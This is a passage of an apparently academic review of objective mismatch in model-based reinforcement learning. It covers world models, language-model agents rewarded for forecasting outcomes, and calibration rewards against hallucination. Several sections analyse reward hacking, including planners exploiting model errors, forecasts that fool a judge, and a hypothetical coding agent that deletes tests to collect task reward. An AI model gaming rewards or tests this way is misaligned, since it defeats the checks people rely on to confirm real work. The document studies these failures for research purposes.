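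The usual training objective is likelihood. The model earns credit for giving high probability to the next states that actually occurred, whatever reward they brought. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the theorem that usually justifies this. It limits how far a policy's return in the model can be from its real return. For the policy that collected the data, the limit is

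√2 × γ × R_max × √ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the model's average error, R_max is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100 in total. An error of 0.0001 gives a limit of 140, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee an estimate within 1 of the truth, the error would have to be about five billionths. A perfect model is therefore good enough for planning, but the theorem offers little assurance about a merely good one.

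### Comparing likelihood with reward

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested whether agents earn more reward when their models have higher likelihood. They used the term "objective mismatch" for the problem of training a model to predict accurately but using it to get high reward.

The experiments used PETS, an agent that plans with neural networks trained to maximize likelihood, on two simulated tasks. In cartpole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole. In half cheetah, it makes a two-legged robot run. The researchers trained 1,000 models for cartpole and 2,400 for half cheetah, and measured each model's reward as the average of 10 trials. The table shows how strongly reward correlated with likelihood on three kinds of data, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

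| Data used to measure likelihood | Cartpole | Half cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert runs with very high reward | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| The agent's own runs | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| States and actions from across the whole space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Even at the highest correlation, 0.59, likelihood accounts for only about a third of the variation in reward. But the test in the bottom row is harsh, because it includes many states that the planner never needs. The correlations also rose slightly when Lambert and colleagues scored models on whole runs instead of randomly shuffled steps.

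The mismatch also appeared within single training runs. On cartpole, reward peaked and then fell while the model's error on held-out data was still slowly decreasing.

In another experiment, the researchers took a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. This proves that two models can have almost the same likelihood and very different rewards. It doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces a bad model, because the researchers were looking for one.

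Their proposed fix was to give errors less weight the further they are from the best route through the task. On cartpole, this helped when there was little training data but made results more variable when there was a lot. Training only on points very close to the best route failed because the planner sometimes strayed from it. The method requires knowing the best route in advance, but in most real tasks the goal is to find that route.

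Weighting errors by reward would avoid this requirement, but Lambert and colleagues expected it to work badly because the model would become accurate near the goal but not on the steps that lead there. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) describes later methods that instead give more weight to situations that strongly affect how the policy is learning. The paper's own method still trains the model for prediction, but can score forecasts over many steps, since a planner relies on those.

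### Why planning with an accurate model can fail

A model with limited capacity may spend it on details that don't affect reward. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves this with a simple example. Each action produces one bit that determines the reward and several that are irrelevant. The model is so limited that it must use a single probability for all the bits an action produces. With nine irrelevant bits, the result might be:

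| | Chance of reward | Chance that each irrelevant bit is 1 | Probability that maximises likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Action 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.49 |

The best fit is the average over all ten bits, so the irrelevant bits outweigh the reward bit and the agent chooses the worse action. The same limited model would give the right values, 0.8 and 0.4, if it trained only on the reward bit. A larger model with a separate probability for each bit would not have this problem. But *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that no model with finite capacity can be accurate about everything, and that planning doesn't require it to be.

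Errors can also matter in only a few states. A model of a mountain road could be right about 999 metres in every thousand and wrong about where the road bends above a cliff. Its average error would be tiny, but a car that relied on it would crash. Large errors about places the car never visits do no harm. Small errors can also grow when the model bases new predictions on its earlier ones. If each step multiplies the error by 1.2, an error of 1 millimetre becomes about 95 millimetres after 25 steps.

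Planning also makes errors matter more, because a planner picks the plan the model rates highest. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans that are all really worth 50, and the model's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10. On average, the highest estimate will be about 82. If there is also a plan that is really worth 70, and the model estimates it correctly, the planner will almost certainly reject it and earn 50. With a million plans, the highest estimate rises to about 99 on average, so a more thorough search widens the gap between the chosen plan's estimated and real value.

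*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) describes how a learning agent may exploit its own model by seeking out the small fraction of states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. This resembles reward hacking, in that predicted reward rises while real reward doesn't.

An agent that keeps learning from the real environment can correct such errors by trying the overrated plan, getting a poor result, and adding that result to the model's training data. An agent that learns only from old recordings can't test its plans this way. Wei and colleagues explain that designers of these agents often add a penalty for plans that rely on uncertain predictions.

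### Falling error and falling reward

In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) looked for a way to predict when planning with a model will fail. They trained world models on 872 episodes of people playing LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game. In one run, the planner's average return peaked at 153 and later collapsed, while the model's error on held-out data kept falling.

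Five of eight runs with identical data and settings collapsed. In another comparison, the same starting seed led to a collapse on one type of graphics card but not on another. In a comparison of five runs, the one with the worst late prediction error had by far the best return.

They then checked 108 statistics calculated from the models and the recorded data. None predicted the collapses better than chance after allowing for the number of statistics tried, and the best candidate failed on 12 new runs. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers had claimed, based on a single run, that one measure could pick out good models. They withdrew the claim after testing more runs.

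The cause of the collapses remains unclear. The planner may have exploited errors in the model, but there were clear signs of this only in the most severe collapse, where its predicted return near the ground doubled while its real return fell. The models also predicted crashes poorly. A crash loses 100 points, but when the models simulated one 25 steps ahead, they predicted a loss of only 7 to 10. This was just as true in the runs that did not collapse, so it doesn't explain why the others did.

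LunarLander may be an unusually difficult case because much of the reward depends on rare events at the end of an episode. None of eight runs collapsed on Reacher, a simulated arm whose reward depends almost entirely on what the agent can currently observe. But lower prediction error can also accompany worse performance in very different agents. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) includes one such case with language models.

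The LunarLander models were still useful. A policy trained entirely inside one of them averaged 190 points on new episodes, about the same as an agent that learned without a model and needed 65 times as much real experience. But the researchers had found the good models by letting the planner act in the game, and could not have identified them from the models' prediction errors.

### Training the model for its decisions

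If accuracy is the wrong target, a designer can train the model for its role in choosing actions. Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers on objective mismatch and divided the solutions into four families:

- **Distribution correction** adjusts for differences between the data used in training and the situations that the current policy would really meet.
- **Control as inference** treats learning the model and choosing actions as parts of one probability problem, so that both can share an objective.
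- **Value equivalence** requires the model to give the right values, even if it gets other details wrong.
- **Differentiable planning** makes the whole planning process adjustable, so that training can trace a disappointing result back to the model and correct it.

A value-equivalent model gives actions the correct values but can still describe the world badly. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 100. A model that predicts a single state worth 50 gives the action the correct average value, although that state never occurs.

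The best-known example is MuZero, which DeepMind introduced for board games and Atari games. It turns its observations into a hidden state and predicts how each action would change that state, along with the reward, the long-term value and the likely best move. It plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and concentrates on promising ones. As *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains, the search results then serve as training targets for the model's predictions of values and moves. MuZero's training doesn't require it to reconstruct its observations.

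MuZero's model still gets credit for predicting accurately, like a rule in XCS. It differs from a model trained on likelihood only in what it has to predict.

Eysenbach and colleagues went further by letting reward affect the model directly. Their method trains a classifier to distinguish real changes of state from simulated ones. The policy receives the reward it earns inside the model, minus a penalty when the classifier labels a change as unrealistic. The model is trained on the same objective, so training favours simulations that look real and lead to high reward.

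The best model under this objective is optimistic because it gives each sequence of events a probability proportional to its true probability times its reward. If two sequences are equally likely and earn 1 and 3, the model gives them probabilities of 25% and 75%, so it simulates an average reward of 2.5 when the true average is 2. In this simple case, the penalty for unrealistic simulations exactly cancels the exaggeration. More generally, Eysenbach and colleagues proved that their objective never overestimates the policy's real return if the classifier is perfect. This protects against exploitation, but the model's forecasts are misleading without the penalty.

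*Optimistic World Models* (2026) also adds reward to the model's objective. Optimism can help an agent explore, because the agent tries actions that a realistic model might dismiss. In small problems where the agent can list every state, such an agent is guaranteed to reach the best policy if the weight on reward shrinks to zero slowly enough. In practice, a simplified version of the method performed about as well as earlier model-based agents, and better on some tasks where exploration was hard.

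### What a decision-trained model gives up

A model that predicts states can be reused for new goals without retraining, because the physics stays the same. Lambert and colleagues took models trained while the cart was balancing its pole at the centre of the track and used them to balance the pole elsewhere. This worked well for nearby positions but less well for distant ones, where the models had little training data.

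The value-equivalent model in the earlier example cannot adapt this way. Suppose the two real states become worth 80 and 0 instead of 0 and 100. Their average falls from 50 to 40, but the model can't calculate the new average because it has merged the two states into one that doesn't exist. It has the same weakness as the habit controller in Daw and colleagues' account of rats.

A value-equivalent model is also harder to check. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) points out that such a model's hidden states need not correspond to any real states. A developer can compare the model's predicted rewards with real ones, but may not be able to see why it makes those predictions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that Voelcker and colleagues found MuZero's representations to be systematically miscalibrated in situations that differed from those in training.

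People can watch a video model's predictions and check them by eye. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) tested the world model in the Minecraft agent Dreamer 4 by having a person play inside it. The player tried 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and the model simulated 14 of them well enough for the player to complete them. The player completed only five in an earlier model, Oasis, which tended to fill the scene with large structures after the player had placed only a few blocks. The player could see this fault immediately, though a measure of average prediction error might have hidden it.

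### Which approach earns more reward

The strongest broad evidence favours models trained mainly on prediction. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, which learns to reconstruct its observations and to predict future hidden states and rewards. Its policy learns to earn reward in sequences that the model predicts. With the same settings for every task, DreamerV3 matched or beat specialised methods on most of the more than 150 tasks tested. On 57 Atari games, it outscored MuZero with a fraction of the computing power.

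The main exception was a test that allowed only about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, scored highest, but it also restarted levels early, which makes the comparison less fair. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), EfficientZero adds a self-supervised consistency objective to MuZero's method. This objective trains the model's predicted hidden states to agree with those computed from later observations, so EfficientZero also learns partly from general prediction.

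Comparing MuZero with DreamerV3 can't isolate the effect of the training objective, because the two systems differ in many other ways. In a more controlled test on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues changed DreamerV3 so that either the reconstruction errors or the reward and value errors no longer shaped the model's hidden states. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction, probably because every observation provides something to learn from, while rewards may be rare.

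In both versions of that test, the agent still learned to predict rewards and trained its policy to maximise them, so the result does not show that reward is unnecessary. It supports using general prediction to learn what the world is like and reward to choose actions.

Dreamer 4 takes the same approach with a much larger model. It learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without practicing in the game, and found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long test episodes. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for a pretrained vision-language model fine-tuned to imitate players. Training in imagination also did better than imitation when both started from the same world model. Dreamer 4 was compared only with agents trained by imitation, so these results don't show how a value-equivalent model would have done.

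Two precautions probably made exploitation less likely. Half of Dreamer 4's training clips showed players succeeding at a task, and a world model that learned from these would have predicted success too often. Hafner and colleagues therefore trained the model's predictions of the world only on clips chosen without regard to success. They also penalised the policy for moving too far from the behaviour it had learned from people, which kept it closer to situations covered by the model's training data.

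### Choosing a video model for a robot

Studies of robots and other simulated agents suggest that developers often measure the wrong kind of accuracy. In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let agents preview possible moves with a video model before acting. In one task, an agent had to identify an object that was partly hidden or seen from an awkward angle. Its success rate rose from 50% without a video model to 65% with the best one.

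Video that followed the action the agent was considering helped more than better-looking video, which did not reliably improve success. Fine-tuning on records of actions and their results also helped more than switching to a stronger video generator. A simple rule-based agent succeeded 39% of the time alone, 61% with a fine-tuned model of 1.5 billion parameters, and 63% with one about nine times as large.

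In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between visual quality and usefulness across 14 models. This is weaker evidence against prediction than it may seem, because some of their visual measures, such as sharpness and attractive lighting, don't compare the video with what really happened. A clear, well-lit video can score well on both even if it shows a robot grasping a cup it would actually have dropped.

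A more direct check is whether policies succeed as often inside the model as they do in reality. *ProWorld* (2026) made this comparison for 12 pairs of robot policies and tasks. Success rates in its model correlated with real ones at 0.95, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 for two other models. However, its model overestimated how often bad policies succeed. On the fitted line, a policy with a real success rate of 10% would appear to succeed 26% of the time. Adding examples of failure to the training data lowered the 26% to 19%.

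## Language-model agents rewarded for predicting what their actions do

When a single language model both predicts and acts, training it to predict also changes the weights it uses to choose actions. Three designs from 2026 reward a language model for forecasting the results of its actions. One gives this reward before the model receives any task reward, another multiplies the task reward by a forecast score, and the third adds a forecast score to the task reward.

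All three teams ran tests on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the garbage can. The agent types commands like "go to countertop 1" and reads a description of what happens.

### Prediction first, task reward later

In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) made prediction a separate stage of training, which they call RWML.

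1. The untrained model attempts each training task several times, and the researchers record every action and the observation that followed.
2. The model reads the history up to some point and one recorded action. It reasons about the action, then writes the observation it expects.
3. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, compares the forecast ŝ with the real observation s.

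The reward is

r = 1 if d(ŝ, s) < τ, and 0 otherwise

where d is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, and τ is a threshold, set to 0.2 for ALFWorld. A forecast can earn the full reward even if its wording differs from the real observation.

The training method, GRPO, has the model write several forecasts for the same case and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If two forecasts out of eight are right, each right one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that case. Yu and colleagues therefore kept only one in ten of the easy cases, which made up about 30% of cases. To identify them, they trained a helper model on a tenth of the data, had it predict each remaining case ten times, and counted a case as easy if at least one prediction came close.

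They also tested the method on τ²-Bench, where an agent handles customer-service requests by talking to a simulated customer and using software tools. The table gives average success rates over three runs.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Supervised prediction | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| Prediction reward | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Task reward | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Supervised prediction, then task reward | 80.4% | 40.3% |
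| Prediction reward, then task reward | 87.9% | 43.7% |

On ALFWorld, the prediction reward helped much less than the task reward. On τ²-Bench, the two rewards worked about equally well, and combining them worked best on both benchmarks. When the researchers repeated the τ²-Bench test with GPT-4.1 as the customer and longer conversations, agents trained on the prediction reward alone scored 45.3%, and adding the task reward raised this only to 46.0%.

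Supervised training on the same cases, in which the model learned to reproduce the next observation word for word, left it worse at both benchmarks than no training. Yu and colleagues blame the emphasis on exact wording. The model also learned to answer without reasoning, because the recordings contained none to imitate, but they doubt that this explains the whole decline. The ALFWorld model also lost general knowledge. Its score on one broad test fell from 77% to 67%, while the model trained with RWML scored 75%.

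### Forecasts that fool the scorer

The quality of a prediction reward depends on how well it compares predicted observations with actual ones. Yu and colleagues tried replacing the embedding model with a larger language model as judge. In one case, the judge gave full marks to the agent's prediction that the next observation "will describe the contents of countertop 1", even though the prediction named no objects.

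Agents trained on the judge's graded scores succeeded at 3.6% of ALFWorld tasks. Those trained on all-or-nothing scores from the same judge reached 14.5%, barely better than with no training. The researchers conclude that all-or-nothing rewards are harder to game, but their τ²-Bench results don't support this, because graded scores did slightly better there (33.7% against 31.3%).

The embedding comparison has weaknesses too. Yu and colleagues warn that a threshold above 0.5 would encourage generic descriptions. The embedding distance may barely change when a forecast of a tool's output leaves out an important field, so on τ²-Bench they scored those forecasts by word overlap instead. Using embeddings for all forecasts lowered success from 38.8% to 34.7%.

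Two people judged forecasts without knowing which model wrote them, as a check that the model had learned more than how to satisfy the automatic scorer. By their stricter standard, accuracy rose from 11% to 67% on ALFWorld and from 13% to 61% on τ²-Bench. The automatic scores had risen from 17% to 76% and from 19% to 74%, so most of the measured improvement was real.

### How much of the gain comes from accurate prediction

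An agent's forecasts and actions can both improve without one causing the other. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* tested this by repeating RWML-style training with deliberately useless rewards. One model earned reward for matching an observation from an unrelated moment, and a coin flip decided another model's reward. The table gives the results on ALFWorld, where the agent normally sees a list of the actions it can take.

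| Reward during training | Correct forecasts | Success with action list | Success without list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 0.02% |
| Matching the real observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 9.0% |
| Matching an unrelated observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 14.5% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 14.3% |

With the action list, the coin flip produced almost three quarters as much gain as real observations. Without the list, the model trained on real observations did worst of the three trained models, although it made the best forecasts.

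All three kinds of training made the agents less repetitive. With the list, the untrained agent spent about 25% of its steps in cycles, compared with 2% to 3% for the trained agents. The trained agents also compared alternative actions more often before choosing. These habits may explain much of the improvement, and the agents acquired them without learning correct facts about the environment.

Yu and colleagues' own control rewarded the model only for formatting its answer correctly. The model trained this way reached 15.1% on ALFWorld, so they credited the rest of RWML's gain to knowledge of the environment. The coin-flip result undermines that inference. A format reward stops changing the model once every answer is formatted correctly, because all the answers in a group then get the same score. Coin-flip rewards keep giving answers different scores throughout training, which might be why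 they had a larger effect.

The experiments with useless rewards did not go on to train on task reward, so accurate prediction may still account for the rise from 81.0% to 87.9%. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* cites some independent support for this, a 2025 experiment on Rubik's cubes by Gupta and colleagues in which models that represented the cube's state more accurately gained more from later training.

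### Multiplying the task reward by a forecast score

In Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Agent*, the agent makes forecasts while it works. After choosing an action, it predicts the next few observations, and the system scores each forecast from 0 to 1 by how much of its text matches what happened. The combined reward for an action is

R = R_task × (1 + R_pre)

where R_task is the discounted task reward that followed the action and R_pre is the discounted sum of its forecast scores.

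Suppose two attempts at a task both succeed and earn a task reward of 1. The agent makes one forecast per action, and its forecasts score 0.9 in the first attempt and 0.2 in the second, so the total rewards are 1.9 and 1.2. Role-Agent compares actions taken in the same situation, so if these are the only two compared, the second counts as below average and becomes less likely. Wang and colleagues intend this, because a success the agent didn't predict may have been luck.

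A failed attempt gets zero reward, however good its forecasts were. Adding the scores instead would give a failed attempt with a forecast score of 0.95 almost as much reward as an ordinary success.

However, a poor forecast is only weak evidence that an agent got lucky, because even an agent that searches sensibly can't know what is inside a closed cupboard. XCS has similar trouble telling a bad rule from a situation that is hard to predict.

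Role-Agent's second component groups failed attempts by type of mistake and gives the agent more practice on similar tasks. The researchers removed each component in turn from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and also tested the model on WebShop, a simulated online store.

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component (GiGPO) | 86.7% | 65.0% |
| Prediction reward only | 87.5% | 66.9% |
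| Extra practice only | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Both | 90.9% | 71.9% |

Adding the prediction reward to the extra practice raised success by 2.9 points on ALFWorld and 3.6 on WebShop. On its own, the prediction reward added only 0.8 and 1.9 points. Results varied by about one point between runs, so the ALFWorld gain from prediction alone could be chance. Wang and colleagues did not try unrelated observations or coin flips as controls, which would show whether the forecasts had to be accurate.

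Forecasting further ahead reduced the agent's success on ALFWorld, from 90.9% when forecasts covered 5% of the maximum number of steps to 75.6% when they covered 20%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra text distracted the agent, or that distant forecasts led to guesswork and reward hacking, but they did not test these explanations. Another possible explanation is that a longer horizon makes prediction a larger part of the reward, because R_pre adds up the scores for every step ahead.

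### Adding forecast accuracy to the score

Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, applied prediction to search problems where testing a candidate is expensive. In the main experiment, the agent designs molecules, and an evaluator scores them on five properties, such as how easy they are to make. Before submitting a molecule, the agent must predict all five properties and the overall score. The reward for that step is

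r = 0.8 × (evaluator's score) + 0.2 × (1 − prediction error)

The agent's reward for a sequence of attempts is the highest r in it, so a bad or badly predicted molecule does not lower this reward if a later one has a higher r.

With 3,000 evaluations, WMLLM's best molecules averaged 4.385, while the strongest of six other methods averaged 4.214. Most of the agent's improvement seems to come from making predictions rather than from being rewarded for them. Without predictions or reinforcement learning, the same agent averaged 4.071. Requiring it to predict before acting, still without reinforcement learning, raised the average to 4.329. Adding reinforcement learning, which rewarded both good molecules and good predictions, raised it by another 0.056, less than the variation between runs. Li and colleagues didn't test a version that kept reinforcement learning but removed only the reward for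 accuracy.

The method also improved results on three mathematical search problems, including packing circles into a square, and raised the success rate on ALFWorld from 30.0% to 43.6%. In the mathematical tests, the comparison agent made no predictions, so these results also can't separate the effect of making predictions from the effect of being rewarded for them.

### The incentive to stay with what is predictable

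The proofs about forecasts that steer decisions give a reason to worry about these rewards, because an agent can raise its accuracy by seeking predictable outcomes. ALFWorld gives agents many chances to do this. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, trained a separate world model on ALFWorld. Its forecasts were exactly right for 99.7% of new observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed unseen objects. Leaving cupboards shut therefore makes an agent's forecasts more accurate, even when it has to open them to find a mug.

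RWML's reward doesn't create this incentive. The action is already fixed when the model makes its forecast, so the model can't improve its score by choosing an action that is easier to predict. In the next stage, only task success earns reward. Training on forecasts could still change the model's actions indirectly, but on ALFWorld the model showed no sign of shifting toward easily predicted actions. Invalid actions and uninformative ones, such as "look" and "examine", fell from 59% of all actions to 39%.

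Role-Agent does create the incentive among successful actions. Suppose one route succeeds 60% of the time with a forecast score of 0.9, and another succeeds 80% of the time with a score of 0.2. Their expected rewards are 0.6 × 1.9 = 1.14 and 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, so the less successful route has the higher expected reward. With one forecast per action, a perfectly predictable route can have a higher expected reward than a completely unpredictable one that succeeds almost twice as often. Role-Agent also compares whole attempts by task success, which should weaken this effect.

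In WMLLM, a molecule that scores 0.9 with a prediction error of 0.5 earns a reward of 0.82, while a familiar one that scores 0.8 with no error earns 0.84. If both scores run from 0 to 1, perfect prediction can make up for a score as much as 0.25 lower. The damage is limited because the search chooses which molecules to keep and build on by their real scores and variety, regardless of how well the agent predicted them.

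None of the three teams measured whether their agents came to favor predictable situations. In Role-Agent, the average forecast score rose from about 0.60 to above 0.70 during training, but the agent may have been forecasting better or choosing easier things to forecast. The correlation of 0.41 between forecast scores and success is equally ambiguous. WMLLM's molecules were about as varied as those of the agent without predictions, but this is weak evidence against such a preference because variety differed so much between runs. A direct test would train agents with and without the prediction reward, then compare how often they explore and how well they forecast a fixed set of situations.

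The incentive could also strengthen reward hacking. In the earlier example of a coding agent, deleting the tests always earns a task reward of 1, and honest work earns it 70% of the time. If the agent's forecasts score a perfect 1 when it deletes the tests and 0.7 when it works honestly, Role-Agent's formula gives 2 for cheating and an average of 0.7 × 1.7 = 1.19 for honest work. The advantage of cheating grows from 0.3 to 0.81. The three teams measured task success and forecast accuracy but didn't measure cheating, so their benchmark results don't show whether this happens.

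They also don't show whether the agents became more honest. A good forecast of a cupboard's contents is little evidence that an agent would admit to a mistake. RWML's all-or-nothing reward even discourages the model from expressing uncertainty in its forecast. In one τ²-Bench example, the model listed several possible customer replies in its reasoning, but its forecast stated only one, as if it were certain.

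### Using forecasts without rewarding them

Other methods train an agent to predict without making accuracy part of the reward for its actions. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses two separate training signals on the same model. Task reward adjusts how the model chooses actions, while a supervised signal adjusts how it predicts the observations that followed. The supervised signal does not reward the agent for choosing actions with predictable results. *Model What Matters* (2026) adds a way to select which observations to train on, based on what the agent later uses. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead builds training targets from what the agent needs to know before acting, because the next observation may leave that out.

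Gao and colleagues separate the jobs further. The agent proposes four actions, the world model predicts the result of each, and a critic estimates how likely the agent is to succeed from each predicted result. Training then makes the action with the highest estimate more likely. It doesn't reward an action for being predictable, although a wrong prediction can still distort the critic's estimate.

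To limit such mistakes, the system sometimes tries two actions from the same situation and plays both out to the end. It then gives the critic's comparisons more weight if similar comparisons have recently led to better results. On ALFWorld, the trained agent succeeded at 87.5% of tasks, compared with 63.5% for a standard reinforcement learning method given a similar amount of real experience. On ScienceWorld, a harder set of simulated science tasks, the success rates were 52.9% and 39.3%.

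## Training language models to state how sure they are

A language model can forecast both what its environment will do and whether its own answer is right. Training can reward the accuracy of the second forecast. Standard training rewards only the answer, which encourages guessing.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked an open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. They tried three times, and the model gave a different wrong date each time. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

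Some hallucinations start in pretraining, when a model learns to continue ordinary text. No pattern connects people's names to their birthdays, so the model can only memorise each birthday. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues proved that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but most tests discourage this.

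A typical test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores higher than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed are scored this way. Developers compare models by their scores on such tests, and reinforcement learning for reasoning usually uses the same 1 or 0 as the reward.

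In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but it scored slightly lower on accuracy. As a simple fix, they also had four other models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who wanted to climb a leaderboard would reject it.

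They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If t is 75%, the penalty is 3. At 80% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, but at 70% it is −0.2, so abstaining is better. Stating the rule also lets a cautious model guess when wrong answers carry no penalty. When the question included the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

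OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. But when a model abstains, the user learns only that its confidence was below some threshold. Someone settling a bet and someone checking a drug dose need different thresholds, and a stated probability lets each apply their own.

### Paying for the answer and the confidence

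Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give a probability with every answer. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about the question, answers it, analyses what could be wrong with the answer, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

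R = a − (q − a)²

The first term is the task reward and the second is the Brier penalty. Expanding the square gives q² − 2qa + a². Since a is 0 or 1, a² equals a, and the reward simplifies to

R = 2qa − q²

A right answer therefore earns 2q − q², and a wrong one costs q². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

2qp − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true chance. Its average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

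Suppose a model assigns one answer a 60% chance of being right and another a 30% chance. If it reports those probabilities as its confidence, its expected reward is 0.36 for the first answer and 0.09 for the second. If it gives the first answer but reports 90% confidence, its expected reward is only 0.27.

A model trained only with the Brier penalty could avoid it entirely by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. RLCR also rewards correct answers, which removes the incentive to do this.

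RLCR is a proper decision scoring rule, because a model that picks an answer and forecasts its success is in the same position as an expert who recommends an action. RLCR's rewards match Othman and Sandholm's two-outcome rule. Stating a confidence of q is like paying q² for 2q shares, each worth 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Like the Brier score, RLCR favours models that state lower confidence in the answers that are more likely to be wrong. The earlier model, which was right 70% of the time and always stated 70% confidence, would receive an average reward of 0.49. If it instead stated 90% confidence for half its answers and 50% for the other half, and was right at those rates, it would receive 0.53 with the same overall accuracy.

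RLCR still teaches the model to guess when it is unsure, but to state low confidence in the guess. "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer and earns at most 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if the model states 10% confidence.

### When a surely wrong answer pays more

Some proper scoring rules fail as replacements for the Brier penalty. With the log score, an answer given with confidence q would receive a reward of 1 + ln q if right and ln(1 − q) if wrong. For any given answer, the model would still do best to report its confidence honestly. But if its answer has a 50% chance of being right and it says so, its average reward is 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19. It would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, for a reward of ln 1, which is 0.

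The table shows the average reward for a model that states its confidence honestly.

| Chance that the answer is right | RLCR | Brier penalty doubled | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the log score, a deliberately wrong answer earns more reward on average than an honest attempt on any question the model has less than about a 65% chance of getting right. Doubling the Brier penalty has the same effect below 50%. The score therefore has to be bounded, and the correctness reward has to be large enough to outweigh it. When the model states low confidence, a right answer is penalized more than a wrong one. Damani and colleagues proved that the correctness reward must be at least as large as the biggest such difference at any one confidence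 level. This difference is at most 1 for the Brier score but has no limit for the log score.

The problem appeared in a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from a set of five options and was asked to predict the next one, but it could instead give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With the Brier penalty, the model was right 34.4% of the time. With the log score, it gave the invalid answer on nearly every question, so its accuracy and calibration error were both zero.

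### Results on questions and mathematics

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, which the model has to find among several irrelevant ones. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third.

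They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. An error of 0.37 means stated confidence differs from accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. The "new tasks" in the table are six other sets of questions, on subjects such as general knowledge, science and mathematics.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | New tasks accuracy | New tasks calibration error |
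|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
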